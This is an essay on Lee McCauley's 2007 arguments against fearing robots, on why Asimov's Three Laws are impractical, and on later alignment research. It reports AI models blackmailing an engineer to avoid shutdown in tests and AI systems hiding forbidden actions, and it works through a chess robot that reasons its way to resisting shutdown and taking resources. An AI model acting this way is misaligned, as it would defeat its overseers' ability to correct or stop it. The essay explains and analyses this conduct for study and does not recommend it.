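# Lee McCauley on the Fear of Robots and Asimov's Three Laws

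## Who is Lee McCauley, and what did he write about robots?

Lee McCauley is a computer scientist who worked at the University of Memphis in the 2000s. In 2007 he published three pieces about the public's fear of intelligent robots. He argued that the fear is old and unfounded, and that the most famous safeguard against dangerous robots, the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, would not work in practice. In his view, the people who build robots are responsible for making them safe.

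On the University of Memphis page *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, McCauley recalls discovering Asimov's stories in high school and returning to them as an adult, by which time robots were a professional interest. He was surprised to find in Asimov's essays that Asimov fully expected future robots to run on the Laws. McCauley wondered whether Asimov might have a point, and whether anyone in artificial intelligence or robotics had ever thought seriously about implementing them, so he e-mailed a handful of researchers. He introduced himself as a robotics researcher at the university's FedEx Institute of Technology. He used their answers in two of the three pieces.

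### A builder of "conscious" software

McCauley's research record starts some years earlier. An online index entry, *Lee McCauley*, lists twelve papers from 1998 to 2008. The earliest, "IDA: a cognitive agent architecture", came out of a project that McCauley worked on with Stan Franklin, also of Memphis, and Arpad Kelemen. IDA, short for Intelligent Distribution Agent, was a software agent, a program that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. IDA sensed e-mail from sailors.

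The US Navy assigns each sailor to a new job at the end of a tour of duty. According to Franklin, in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, some 300 trained people, called detailers, did this work full time. A detailer has to reconcile what a sailor wants with what the Navy needs and allows. The Memphis group designed IDA to do the detailer's whole job. The program read free-form messages in ordinary English, looked for jobs that met both sides' constraints, compared them, and negotiated with the sailor by e-mail until it could settle on one. Franklin reports that the program performed as well as the human detailers. He distinguishes it from the larger IDA model, a theory of how minds work, parts of which the group had yet to implement.

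CCRG's *Current Projects*, from the Cognitive Computing Research Group at Memphis, describes the programs that led to IDA. Virtual Mattie, or VMattie, e-mailed people to find out about the coming week's seminars, wrote the announcement and sent it to a mailing list that it kept up to date, all without supervision. CMattie did the same job with a different internal design. IDA applied that design to the Navy's problem, with money from the Office of Naval Research and the Navy's personnel research organisation. A successor, LIDA, added several kinds of humanlike learning.

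The Memphis researchers called this design "conscious" in the sense of global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. CMattie, IDA and LIDA all follow the theory, which treats the brain as a collection of specialised processors, most of which work unconsciously. The processors have access to one small, fleeting memory, the global workspace. The workspace broadcasts its current contents across the processors, and the theory ties consciousness to this broadcast. In a program like IDA, a sailor's objection to a posting might enter the workspace and immediately become available to the parts that remember, deliberate and choose what to do next. Franklin suggests that people go through a full cycle of sensing, broadcasting and selecting an action five to ten times a second. He uses "consciousness" as the name of a general cognitive function, much as psychologists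 use "memory", and this definition doesn't require IDA to feel anything.

One of McCauley's 2007 pieces concerns society's fear of "self-aware automatons". By then McCauley had spent most of a decade working on software that its designers called conscious. In 1999 McCauley, Franklin and Myles Bogner published "An Emotion-Based 'Conscious' Software Agent Architecture", and in 2007 McCauley presented "Demonstrating the Benefit of Computational Consciousness" at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). This work gave McCauley first-hand knowledge of how such machines worked and how limited they were, but also a professional stake in the public not being afraid of them.

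The other papers on the list are more practical. They include work on getting robots and computers to understand informal spoken commands, a paper on teaching programming with Lego robots, and a last one, from 2008, on radio tags for tracking goods in a supply chain. In *MIKI* (2006), McCauley and Sidney D'Mello described a talking directory on a 50-inch plasma screen that guided visitors around the FedEx Institute's classrooms and offices. According to a second index entry, also headed *Lee McCauley*, D'Mello is his most frequent co-author, with five of the twelve papers to Franklin's four. Both indexes leave out two of the three pieces on the fear of robots, including the best-known one.

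### The Three Laws and the fear behind them

Asimov first set out all three Laws in "Runaround", a March 1942 story. In the wording McCauley gives on the University of Memphis page, the First Law forbids a robot to harm people or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". The Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with either of the other two.

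The laws are numbered in order of priority. A robot must refuse its owner's order to hit someone, but it must obey an order to walk into a furnace, because obedience outranks self-preservation, unless going would put a person in danger. Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" is about what happens without the First Law's clause on inaction. Robots working beside people in a radioactive area keep wrecking themselves trying to rescue workers who are in no real danger, so the engineers reduce the First Law to a ban on doing harm. A robot could then let go of a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov named a "Zeroth Law" that ranks above the other three and protects humanity as a whole.

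McCauley told the researchers he e-mailed that Asimov thought of the Laws as mathematics, embedded at so low a level in a robot's brain that the robot could not break them. Asimov's stories often explore the Laws' limits in extreme circumstances, but their characters are astonished when a robot even seems to disobey. McCauley writes on the University of Memphis page that readers come away with the impression that the Laws are nearly perfect. Some of those readers went on to build robots. Roger Clarke, whose two-part article on the Laws in *IEEE Computer* (1993–94) McCauley cites, notes that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his lifelong fascination with robots to reading Asimov's *I, Robot* as a teenager.

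Asimov wrote the laws partly because he was tired of stories in which people made robots and the robots destroyed them. He later recalled that this plot was standard in science fiction when he started out, and that he decided his own robots would not turn on their makers merely to repeat the punishment of Faust. The brothers Earl and Otto Binder had departed from the plot before him. In 1939, under the pen name Eando Binder, they published a story about a sympathetic and misunderstood robot named Adam Link. Asimov admired it and within days had begun a story about a noble robot of his own. The Binders' story was called "I, Robot", a title that Asimov's publisher later used for Asimov's collection against his wishes, as Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) recounts.

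Asimov also saw robots as tools, which people design with safety in mind. In an argument reproduced on an Aberystwyth University page about technophobia, he points out that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wiring has insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves. He even called the Laws obvious and said he was only the first to put them into brief sentences. By his account, a tool should be safe to use, should do its job as long as that is safe, and should stay in one piece unless its use or someone's safety requires otherwise. This claim set McCauley thinking. If the Laws only spell out what every toolmaker already does, it is reasonable to expect real robots to have them, and the practical question is whether anyone can build them in.

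Asimov wrote against what he called the Frankenstein complex, the fear that created beings, above all robots, will turn on their makers. He described it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots", thereby assuming that the fear has no basis. In the first of the 2007 pieces, McCauley defines the complex a little differently, as the public's fear of human technologies that enter a realm people commonly take to be God's. This makes it partly a fear of trespass, which Asimov also answered by denying that a robot was any more of a sacrilege than other artifacts.

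The name fits the films better than it fits Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. As Aberystwyth University points out, Shelley's creature is not evil by nature. Victor Frankenstein runs away as soon as it opens its eyes, and it turns violent only after he and everyone else it meets have rejected it. On that reading, the book is about a maker who will not take responsibility for what he has made, which is much closer to McCauley's conclusion than to the fear he was arguing against.

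### The three pieces of 2007

McCauley presented the first piece, a poster titled "Countering the Frankenstein Complex", at Stanford University in March 2007. It was part of AAAI's *Multidisciplinary Collaboration for Socially Assistive Robotics*, a symposium on robots that help people through social contact. Public fear is a practical problem for that field, since such robots are not much use to people who are afraid of them. In the abstract, McCauley complains that several people had recently made names for themselves partly by "fanning this flame". The poster offered historical evidence of the fear, gave reasons for thinking it unfounded, and proposed a way for AI researchers to calm the public's dread of "a marauding species of homicidal robots". The tone suggests that McCauley finds the whole idea faintly ridiculous.

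"The Frankenstein Complex and Asimov's Three Laws" is a workshop paper, and more measured. It appears in AAAI's *Human Implications of Human-Robot Interaction*. McCauley predicts in the abstract that public fear will be the biggest hurdle for intelligent robots, and says that robotics laboratories should take it into account, especially those building fully autonomous humanoid machines. He treats the Three Laws as Asimov's attempt to soften the fear. He concludes from researchers' e-mails to him, which he calls "unscientific responses", that the Laws are impractical but that the ethical issues are very much on researchers' minds. He argues that roboticists should hold themselves to a standard like the doctors' Hippocratic Oath, one that keeps the spirit of Asimov's Laws.

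That argument has a gap, at least as the workshop abstract presents it. If the Laws cannot restrain robots, the public's fear of them might seem justified. The abstract responds by proposing a professional standard for engineers, but it leaves open whether what people fear could happen.

The third piece, "AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics", takes up that question. It appeared in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* (volume 9, pages 153–164). Its first part covers much the same ground as the workshop paper: the fear, Asimov's response to it, and the opinions of people who work in the field. But McCauley now calls the fear a "deep-seated misconception of technology", whereas in the workshop abstract he had treated it mainly as an obstacle. He also argues against the possibility of a robot rebellion, the "Armageddon" of the title, in which intelligent machines act against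 human control or human survival. He had already promised reasons for calling the fear unfounded in the poster, but the workshop abstract doesn't mention the idea.

The article's reference list gives some sense of whom McCauley was arguing with. It includes *Frankenstein*, the home page of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, and "Why the future doesn't need us", the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning in *Wired* in 2000. It also includes books by Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who both forecast machines more intelligent than people, and three essays from *3 Laws Unsafe*, a 2004 website whose contributors attacked the Laws, one as too simple to be safe and another as a form of oppression of robots.

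Besides the argument against rebellion, McCauley includes suggestions in the journal article for safety constraints, which are limits that designers build into a machine to keep it from doing harm. These may or may not take the form of laws. He also calls for builders to take personal responsibility. He had given up on Asimov's Three Laws as a specification, but he still agreed with Asimov that a robot, like a pressure cooker, should have built-in safeguards against accidents.

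## Why did McCauley conclude that the Three Laws would not work?

McCauley drew his conclusion about the Laws from the replies of researchers he had e-mailed. He had met some of them and knew others from their papers, and almost all of them answered, according to the University of Memphis page. He published five of the replies with the researchers' permission.

He asked them how "implementable" the Laws might be in future intelligent robots. He began his message by saying that the media and Hollywood feed a general fear of such robots. He then quoted the Laws and referred them to Wikipedia for more.

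The survey can't show what roboticists in general thought. McCauley picked the recipients himself and didn't say exactly how many he contacted. All five authors held university posts, two of them at Carnegie Mellon, and none wrote on behalf of a robot manufacturer. McCauley himself called the responses unscientific. But he mainly needed reasons, which readers can judge on their merits however few people gave them.

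None of the five thought anyone could simply build the Laws into a robot, but not all of them dismissed the Laws. David Bourne of Carnegie Mellon wrote that a faithful application was still "a long way off", but didn't rule one out. Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California thought the general ideas were very good, but pointed out that no robotics textbook included the Laws.

Together, the replies raise four practical difficulties. A robot has to recognise people and harm, predict the results of its actions, and choose between harms when it can't prevent them all. Its makers also have to find a way to build the rule into it.

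Suppose a household robot is minding a four-year-old who has pushed a chair up to the stove and is reaching for a pan of boiling water. The robot can grab the child's arm, call out or do nothing. This example builds on an observation that Aaron Sloman, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, shared with McCauley. Sloman said that forcibly restraining a child in danger is good behaviour in a parent, but that the same act might count as harm if a stranger did it.

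### Recognising a person and a harm

A robot has to recognize a human being before it can obey the First Law. Doug Blank, a computer scientist at Bryn Mawr College, told McCauley that most robots couldn't do even this, and that "human" was easier than the other concepts the Laws required, such as "harm", "intentions" and "self". James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon asked how anyone would encode "come to harm" in a digital computer, which deals only with logical and numerical problems.

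Sloman thought the main obstacle was that the Laws are vague, as his example of the child shows. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, had already found this vagueness throughout Asimov's fiction, which he treated as a thought experiment about a design. One mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. In another story, robots realise that their designers could give them a narrow definition of "human", perhaps based on skin colour or accent, so that the First Law would protect only the people who fitted it.

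This difficulty has shrunk more than any other since 2007. Kuffner was right that a computer needs a numerical representation of harm. Language models now have one, which they learned from how the word is used in enormous amounts of text, without a programmer writing out a definition.

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tested how well such a model can apply written rules, including Asimov's. They had a language model recall decisions made by robots and AIs in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and turn each decision into a question with several possible answers, good and bad. Three people then labelled the answers to 51 questions from six works, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and Asimov's own "Runaround". In one question, a spaceship's computer has just killed one crew member and must decide whether to let the other back in.

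The researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a set of rules and asked whether each answer broke them. They counted how often its judgments matched those of three human raters, using only the 189 answers on which all three agreed. They then repeated the test with an instruction to swap good and bad, to imitate a model that somebody had tampered with.

| Rules given to the model | Agreement with raters | Agreement with good and bad swapped |
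|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, revised once by Gemini | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Hippocratic Oath | 93.7% | 64.6% |
| 128 rules drawn from science fiction, revised ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Random guessing would score about 52%, but the fictional machines' own decisions matched the raters' preferences only 21.2% of the time. The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because without rules Gemini couldn't classify an answer as breaking them and had to rate whether it was desirable, which is a vaguer question.

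In the ordinary test, the Three Laws did well, but no better than a single sentence about the good of humanity. Most of the understanding must therefore have come from the model, not Asimov's wording. The wording mattered more when the researchers inverted the model's values. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules work better in that condition because they leave less to interpretation. For example, a robot doesn't need a notion of goodness to tell whether it has left a fenced area. Even so, Gemini's revision of the Laws gained nine answers out of 189 in the ordinary test and did worse than guessing when the model's values were inverted.

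Gemini already knew the stories, and it was judging written descriptions, whereas the robot in the kitchen has to work from what its cameras show. Sermanet and colleagues partly answer the second worry, because their science-fiction rules also scored among the best on a companion test built mostly from robotics images and hospital injury reports. These results don't show what a model would do if it controlled the arm, but Blank's and Kuffner's complaint that machines have no concept of harm no longer holds.

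### Predicting what will happen

Bourne thought the primary issue for robotics was that a robot can follow an instruction without understanding what will come of it. If the robot lunges, for example, the child may flinch and pull the pan down. He told McCauley that a robot should look before it moves its arm rapidly, in case somebody is in the way. He thought it should do so even though it may miss the danger and can never know for certain that an instruction is safe. It can't be certain because looking is also an action whose consequences it ought to check, and so is each further check, without end.

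Blank described the requirement in terms of counterfactuals. The robot has to work out what would happen if it grabbed the child and what would happen if it didn't, then check whether either course breaks the rule. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield built a simple version of this in 2018. They gave a small humanoid robot an extra layer of software that simulated the results of its possible actions and chose among them according to Asimov's Laws. In a few simple laboratory scenarios, the robot kept a second robot, which played the human, out of danger. Blank had thought prediction would come after the robot had mastered the concepts. Vanderelst and Winfield avoided the need for those concepts by specifying in advance what counted as the human and where the danger lay.

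Bourne's regress applies to people as well, and no improvement in AI will remove it. Parents grab their children without first proving that it is safe because they accept some risk. The First Law doesn't allow any, since it forbids harm outright. Clarke points out that in many of Asimov's stories a robot can't act without putting somebody at some risk, so to be useful it has to judge how far it may bend the Law. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie runs at full speed to snatch a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, which strictly speaking hurts her but is plainly the right thing to do.

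Better prediction would make such judgements more accurate, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the Laws do not specify.

### Choosing between harms

Suppose the robot knows that its grip will bruise the child's arm and that the child will be scalded if the robot waits. The First Law forbids the robot to cause the bruise or to allow the scald. Both prohibitions belong to the same law, so the order of priority doesn't help. A parent would compare the two injuries and grab the child, but the First Law doesn't include a rule for comparing harms.

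Sloman reminded McCauley that preventing harm to one person can harm another, and that what hurts somebody now may benefit them later. He noted that the utilitarians, philosophers who judge actions by the total good and harm they do, had run into this problem centuries ago. He granted that Asimov and others had noticed such contradictions and explored some ways out, but objected that the Laws, as written, include no way to resolve them. Matarić argued as an engineer that basic notions of safety are too complicated to fit into a few short, independent rules, which can interfere with each other, as Asimov's own plots show.

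Orders can also conflict. A mother may have told the robot never to touch her child, while the father is shouting at it to do something. Clarke lists similar cases of two people giving inconsistent instructions, and quotes a story that raises the question of whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent person who doesn't understand what the order will lead to.

Bourne objected to how Asimov ranked the laws. Most robots refuse a command to move faster or push harder than their design allows, and he thought they should, because the people who program them make so many mistakes. Protecting the machine then comes before obedience, the reverse of Asimov's ranking. Bourne compared Asimov's arrangement to an army, where a private is supposed to go to their death if an officer commands it. That assumes the officer knows more about the situation than the private does, and even armies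 make exceptions for commanders in the field.

One possible solution is to stop treating the rules as absolute. Anderson (2007), in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, contrasts an absolute duty, which has no exceptions, with a prima facie duty, which a person ought to carry out unless a stronger duty conflicts with it. If the ban on causing harm were prima facie, the robot could bruise the child's arm to prevent the burn. But the robot would then need an account of which duty is stronger, and that account would be much longer than the Three Laws.

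AI developers have gone in this direction. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the "constitution" that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, a 20,000-word document on the values and character the company wants them to have. The Three Laws, by comparison, are 61 words long, and Asimov was relieved to find them ambiguous enough to keep giving him plots.

It is harder to say whether models now resolve such conflicts well, because the *SciFi-Benchmark* scores leave out every answer on which the three raters disagreed. Those answers made up more than a quarter of the total and probably involved the most difficult trade-offs. A model's answer can often match people's judgment when they agree about which harm is worse, but when they disagree, developers have no settled answer to build in.

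### Would the Laws be fair to robots?

McCauley had asked whether anyone could implement the Laws, and Sloman replied that the more basic question was whether anyone should. He called the Laws "pretty silly" and a form of racialism or speciesism. He saw no reason to hold a robot to different ethical laws from a person if it is as intelligent, has been around as long and has as many friends and dependents. He thought it would be unethical in some cases to build the Laws into such a robot.

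This objection depends on the robot being much like a person. Anderson tried to avoid that condition by arguing that the Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics, the study of how machines themselves could act ethically, whatever the machine's moral status. She started from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", about a robot named Andrew who wants people to recognise him as human. The Laws don't cover how people should treat robots, and Anderson thinks it natural to take this omission as permission to treat them as people please. Clarke notes that the Second Law even appears to require a robot to dismantle itself on request.

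Anderson borrows an argument from Immanuel Kant, who held that animals have no moral standing but that people should still treat them well because of what they owe to other people. She argues that people would likewise have good reason to treat a robot like Andrew with respect, even if it had no rights.

Both objections are about justice, and neither gives a reason to think the Laws would fail to restrain a robot. If anything, Sloman's worry is greatest if the Laws succeed, because the robot could not then escape them. McCauley's practical conclusion has to rest on the other replies, especially their points about building a rule into a machine.

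### Building the rule in

Asimov wanted the Laws built so deeply into the robot's brain that it could not break them. Blank thought that if a robot were clever enough to understand the Laws, its designers could no longer do this. Its behaviour would emerge from many lower-level systems working together, and there would be no single place to put a rule. If people told the robot a rule, it would follow it "about as well as humans follow spoken rules". If they tried to wire the rule into the hardware, they would find that they didn't know the system's internal language. He compared this wiring to performing brain surgery to stop someone from breaking the law, and asked how many millions of neurons the surgeon would have to adjust.

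Matarić described a milder version of the problem in the robots of the time. Their safety software was complex and spread through the whole system, and didn't break down easily into a hierarchy of rules.

Blank's description fits today's language models well. Their developers train a network on text and examples, then test it to see what it has learned, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report how far Anthropic has got in instilling written principles this way. Their tests place a model in a fictional dilemma where it could do something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down.

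Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests. This only reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values brought the rate down to about 3%. Another set of examples did at least as well with a small fraction of the text, even though in them the AI advised users about their dilemmas and faced no temptation itself. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action.

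They also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers suspect that science fiction was part of the cause. They think the model responded to the test as if it were the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So the researchers had a model write thousands of new stories about better-behaved AIs. Asimov had also responded to the Frankenstein plot by writing stories about better robots, though his were for human readers.

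With these large improvements, models misbehave much less often, but Asimov's robots could not break the Laws at all. Success on a test can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on situations like those in the test, yet in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had the broader training. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which even Opus 4.5 would take harmful action on its own.

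The same training can also teach different models different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models study documents about a written specification of their values before the usual training in good behaviour, and the values the models ended up with could depend on which specification they had studied. This gives developers another way to influence the result, but it also means that examples of good behaviour don't by themselves determine which principle a model will learn. A robot that has learned from a thousand demonstrations to pull children away from stoves may have learned to protect children, or only to keep people away from stoves.

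Developers may also find it harder to check what a model has learned as models grow more capable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that people at Anthropic and elsewhere may catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of the thinking takes place inside the model without being put into words. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team works on interpretability, the attempt to read a neural network's internal language, which Blank said nobody knew. For years the team mainly aimed to understand a network's mechanisms completely. Over the past year it has turned towards more immediate work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and catching misconduct that doesn't show in its written reasoning. Until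 someone understands the internal language well enough to write rules in it, developers can make a model much more likely to follow a rule, but they can't install one in Asimov's sense.

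## Is the fear of a robot rebellion unfounded?

McCauley claimed that people have long feared robots and that they are wrong to fear them. Novels, plays and films can support the first claim, but the second depends on how machines work, because people can fear something for bad reasons and still be right that it is dangerous.

### A century of robot monsters

Besides *Frankenstein*, McCauley cites material on *R.U.R.*, the play in which the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot". It premiered in Prague on January 25, 1921. Čapek's robots are biological creatures that look like people. They are made in a factory as workers, each able to do the work of two and a half men, and they eventually destroy the human race. *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (The New Atlantis, 2011) points out that earlier artificial beings, such as Frankenstein's monster and the golem of Jewish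 legend, had done harm only on a small scale. The "Armageddon" in McCauley's title fits Čapek's kind of story better than Shelley's.

Čapek owed a great deal to Shelley, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, since both wrote about the hubris of people who try to create artificial life. Čapek also seems to have been criticising the efficiency movement, which emerged just before the First World War and valued workers for their output. If so, his play was at least partly about what factories did to people, and not simply a forecast about machines.

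Western Sydney University's *From HAL 9000 to M3GAN* traces the evil robot in film from *Metropolis* in 1927 through the Terminator to the murderous doll M3GAN, and connects it with anxieties about the future of the relationship between people and robots.

Szollosy (2017), in *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots*, asks why films and newspapers so often present robots as monsters, whatever the robots are for. In one headline, a vacuum cleaner "attacks" a South Korean housewife's hair. Szollosy explains this as projection, the psychoanalytic idea that people attribute to something else what they would rather not face in themselves. He places the robot in a line of monsters that includes Mr Hyde, vampires and zombies, and thinks it expresses a worry that science and reason are making people less human.

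That might explain why a journalist would portray a vacuum cleaner as a villain, but it can't show that robots are safe. Someone may fear a neighbour's dog because another dog bit them as a child, and the neighbour's dog may still bite.

Stories are also weak evidence of what people believe, since plenty of people enjoy vampire films without believing in vampires. Polls are more direct evidence. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. This is good evidence of unease, but people can want AI to slow down because of their jobs or their children's schooling. McCauley was clearly right that the rebellious robot is an old and popular figure, but it is harder to say how many people seriously expect a rebellion.

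### What McCauley's contemporaries warned of

McCauley didn't name the people he accused of stirring up the fear in his poster's abstract, but his journal article cites four well-known writers who had quite different expectations about the future of intelligent machines: Kevin Warwick, Bill Joy, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, held the view closest to that of the films. *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (Whitby, 2000) recounts his prediction that machines would soon be vastly more intelligent than people and would therefore come to dominate them. The Warwick book that McCauley cites, *I, Cyborg*, is about Warwick having electronics implanted in his own body.

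Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots. In his *Wired* essay he stressed that the products of all three might be able to copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could start something nobody could stop. This scenario doesn't require any machine to resent its makers. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

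Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, expected competition from more efficient robots to squeeze people out of existence unless governments intervened, according to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with AI that matches people across most tasks. He thought taxes could support the human population for a long time, and he also wanted laws requiring intelligent machines to be safe and subservient.

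Sotala and Yampolskiy compare this kind of competition with what happened to working horses in Britain. Nobody was hostile to the horses, but their number fell from a peak of 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. The horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage wouldn't have paid for their feed.

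Kurzweil is usually considered an optimist, and he expected machine intelligence to become closely integrated with human society. But Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he also considered it a possible catastrophic risk and doubted that anyone could yet devise a strategy to guarantee its safety. He thought the best available protection was to foster good values in society, so that the machines would be more likely to reflect them.

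An argument that robots would never want to rebel is therefore a reply to Warwick, but it does little to answer Joy or Moravec, who described how people could lose out to machines that do not want to rebel.

### The case that machines would not rebel

In the journal article's abstract, McCauley says he will argue against the idea of a robot rebellion, but he doesn't give his premises. The references include John Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, which introduced genetic algorithms, programs that improve a population of candidate solutions by copying, varying and selecting them. McCauley may have considered whether machines could evolve hostile motives, but the reference alone doesn't show what he concluded.

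Sloman set out a similar view in his reply to McCauley, which the University of Memphis page reproduces. He thought it very unlikely that intelligent machines could treat people worse than people already treat each other, even in supposedly civilised countries. Much human cruelty comes from religious intolerance, nationalism, racialism, greed and sadism. Sloman expected more intelligent machines to be less prone to these and to have "far better goals to pursue".

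He added that if people could find a way to raise children so that none became monsters, the same methods should work on machines with humanlike minds. Designers of machines without humanlike minds would have the same responsibilities as people who design nuclear power plants or giant dams. He thought most threats from robots in the foreseeable future would be tiny by comparison, partly because progress in AI was so hard.

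The comparison with people offers limited reassurance, because people have organised wars and genocides, and a machine that behaved no worse could still be terrible. Machines may also have advantages that no human tyrant has had. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that machines could copy themselves, and might coordinate better and think faster than people, so they wouldn't need to be much more intelligent than us to be dangerous.

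Sloman's claim that intelligence brings better goals is the most doubtful step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with any goal, including one that people would consider worthless. An intelligent machine would probably understand what people value, but it might not share those values, just as people often understand each other's values and still disagree.

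Even a goal that sounds good can turn out badly. If a powerful machine set out to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, it might alter their brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide.

Sloman's point about upbringing is conditional, and nobody has met the condition. Societies have long tried to instil their chosen values in children and still have no reliable method. They back up their efforts with rewards and punishments, which might have no effect on a machine much more powerful than the people raising it.

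His comparison with nuclear plants and dams has held up better. In 2007, the year of McCauley's three pieces, a robot cannon malfunctioned, killing nine people and wounding fourteen. Accidents like this support McCauley's view that safety is the builders' job, though they also show that a robot can be deadly without having desires or rebelling.

The reassurance about slow progress was bound to become outdated because it was based on the machines of its time. So was a remark by Andrew Ng, then a vice president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, as Scientific American recalled. By 2026, Lindsey reports, AI systems had attacked real computer systems.

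### Would a machine have a motive?

Other sceptics argue, with a narrower focus than Sloman, that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the desire for power. Whitby accepted that machines could in principle come to dominate humanity, but denied that this was inevitable. He rejected Warwick's view that intelligence alone brings power, pointing out that the most intelligent people don't rule human societies. Seizing power would also take a great deal of effort, including learning how the world works, and Whitby wondered why a robot would bother. He suspected that people who assumed it would were projecting human motives onto it.

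The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same point in 2015 when he said that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* asks why even a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and recommends worrying about economic disruption, failures in life-critical systems and bad actors with AI weapons.

Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* argues that robots would have no motive to rebel. Living things have their own desires because they evolved through a long process of reproduction, variation and natural selection. An AI has no such history, so it will have whatever values people choose to give it. Robot soldiers could be dangerous, but they would be carrying out their makers' intentions.

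This is a good argument against fearing robots that resent their slavery, as in *R.U.R.*, or that crave power for its own sake. But it assumes that a machine would resist human control only if it had some such desire.

Steve Omohundro challenged that assumption in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), a year after McCauley's article. He used the example of a chess-playing robot to argue that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep running and gain resources, because both usually help it achieve more of that goal.

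Suppose such a robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible. It plays ten games a day and wins six of them. Its owner plans to switch it off in ten days, by which time it should have won 60 games. If it ran for 100 days, it would win 600.

Now suppose the robot sees a way to stop its owner from switching it off. The attempt has an even chance of working, and if it fails, the owner will switch the robot off at once. The robot compares its expected wins:

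- If it cooperates, it wins 60 games.
- If it resists, it wins 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 0 = 300 games.

So it resists, and with these numbers it would resist whenever its chance of success was better than one in ten. It does so only because it can't win games after being switched off, not because it fears dying or has anything against its owner.

The same reasoning applies to resources. If extra computing power would raise the robot's success rate from 60% to 70%, it could win 700 games in 100 days instead of 600. It therefore has a reason to acquire more computers, and its goal does not rule out taking other people's.

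Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute to Jenkins the argument that a machine will act against people only if somebody programs it to value itself over them. The chess robot example also counters this argument, because the robot places no value on itself.

### Designing the motive away

The best reply to Omohundro is that the motive comes from the robot's design. Ordinary chess software is also designed to win, but it chooses only among moves on the board. None of those moves affects its power supply, which the software doesn't represent at all. Omohundro's argument applies to machines that plan ahead in the wider world, take into account that people can stop them, and can act to prevent it. A robot vacuum cleaner of 2007 did none of this, so McCauley had good reason to find the idea of it rebelling absurd.

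A designer could also change the goal. If the robot aims for the highest percentage of wins rather than the highest number, it scores 60% whether it runs for ten days or a hundred, and has nothing to gain by resisting shutdown. But it would still benefit from extra computing power, and if it improves with practice, it would again have a reason to keep running.

Alternatively, the designer could count only the games the owner asks for. Then the robot gains nothing by playing on after the owner has had enough, but it gains by talking the owner into another game. Each fix removes one reason for unwanted behaviour but may leave or create another.

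Sotala and Yampolskiy come to a similar judgment. They find it intuitively appealing that machines would have no motive to act against people, but think there are strong theoretical arguments against this idea. Good design might partly work around the drives that Omohundro described. But they warn that the parts of a complicated system may interact in ways its designers didn't foresee and give it goals nobody intended.

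This reply is harder to apply to today's language models. The designer of the chess robot can rewrite its goal, but the developers of a language model have no such direct control. It is also unclear how far a model consistently pursues a single goal. Omohundro's calculation may therefore describe some models poorly, which is a reason to be cautious about his prediction but not evidence that those models are safe.

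### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

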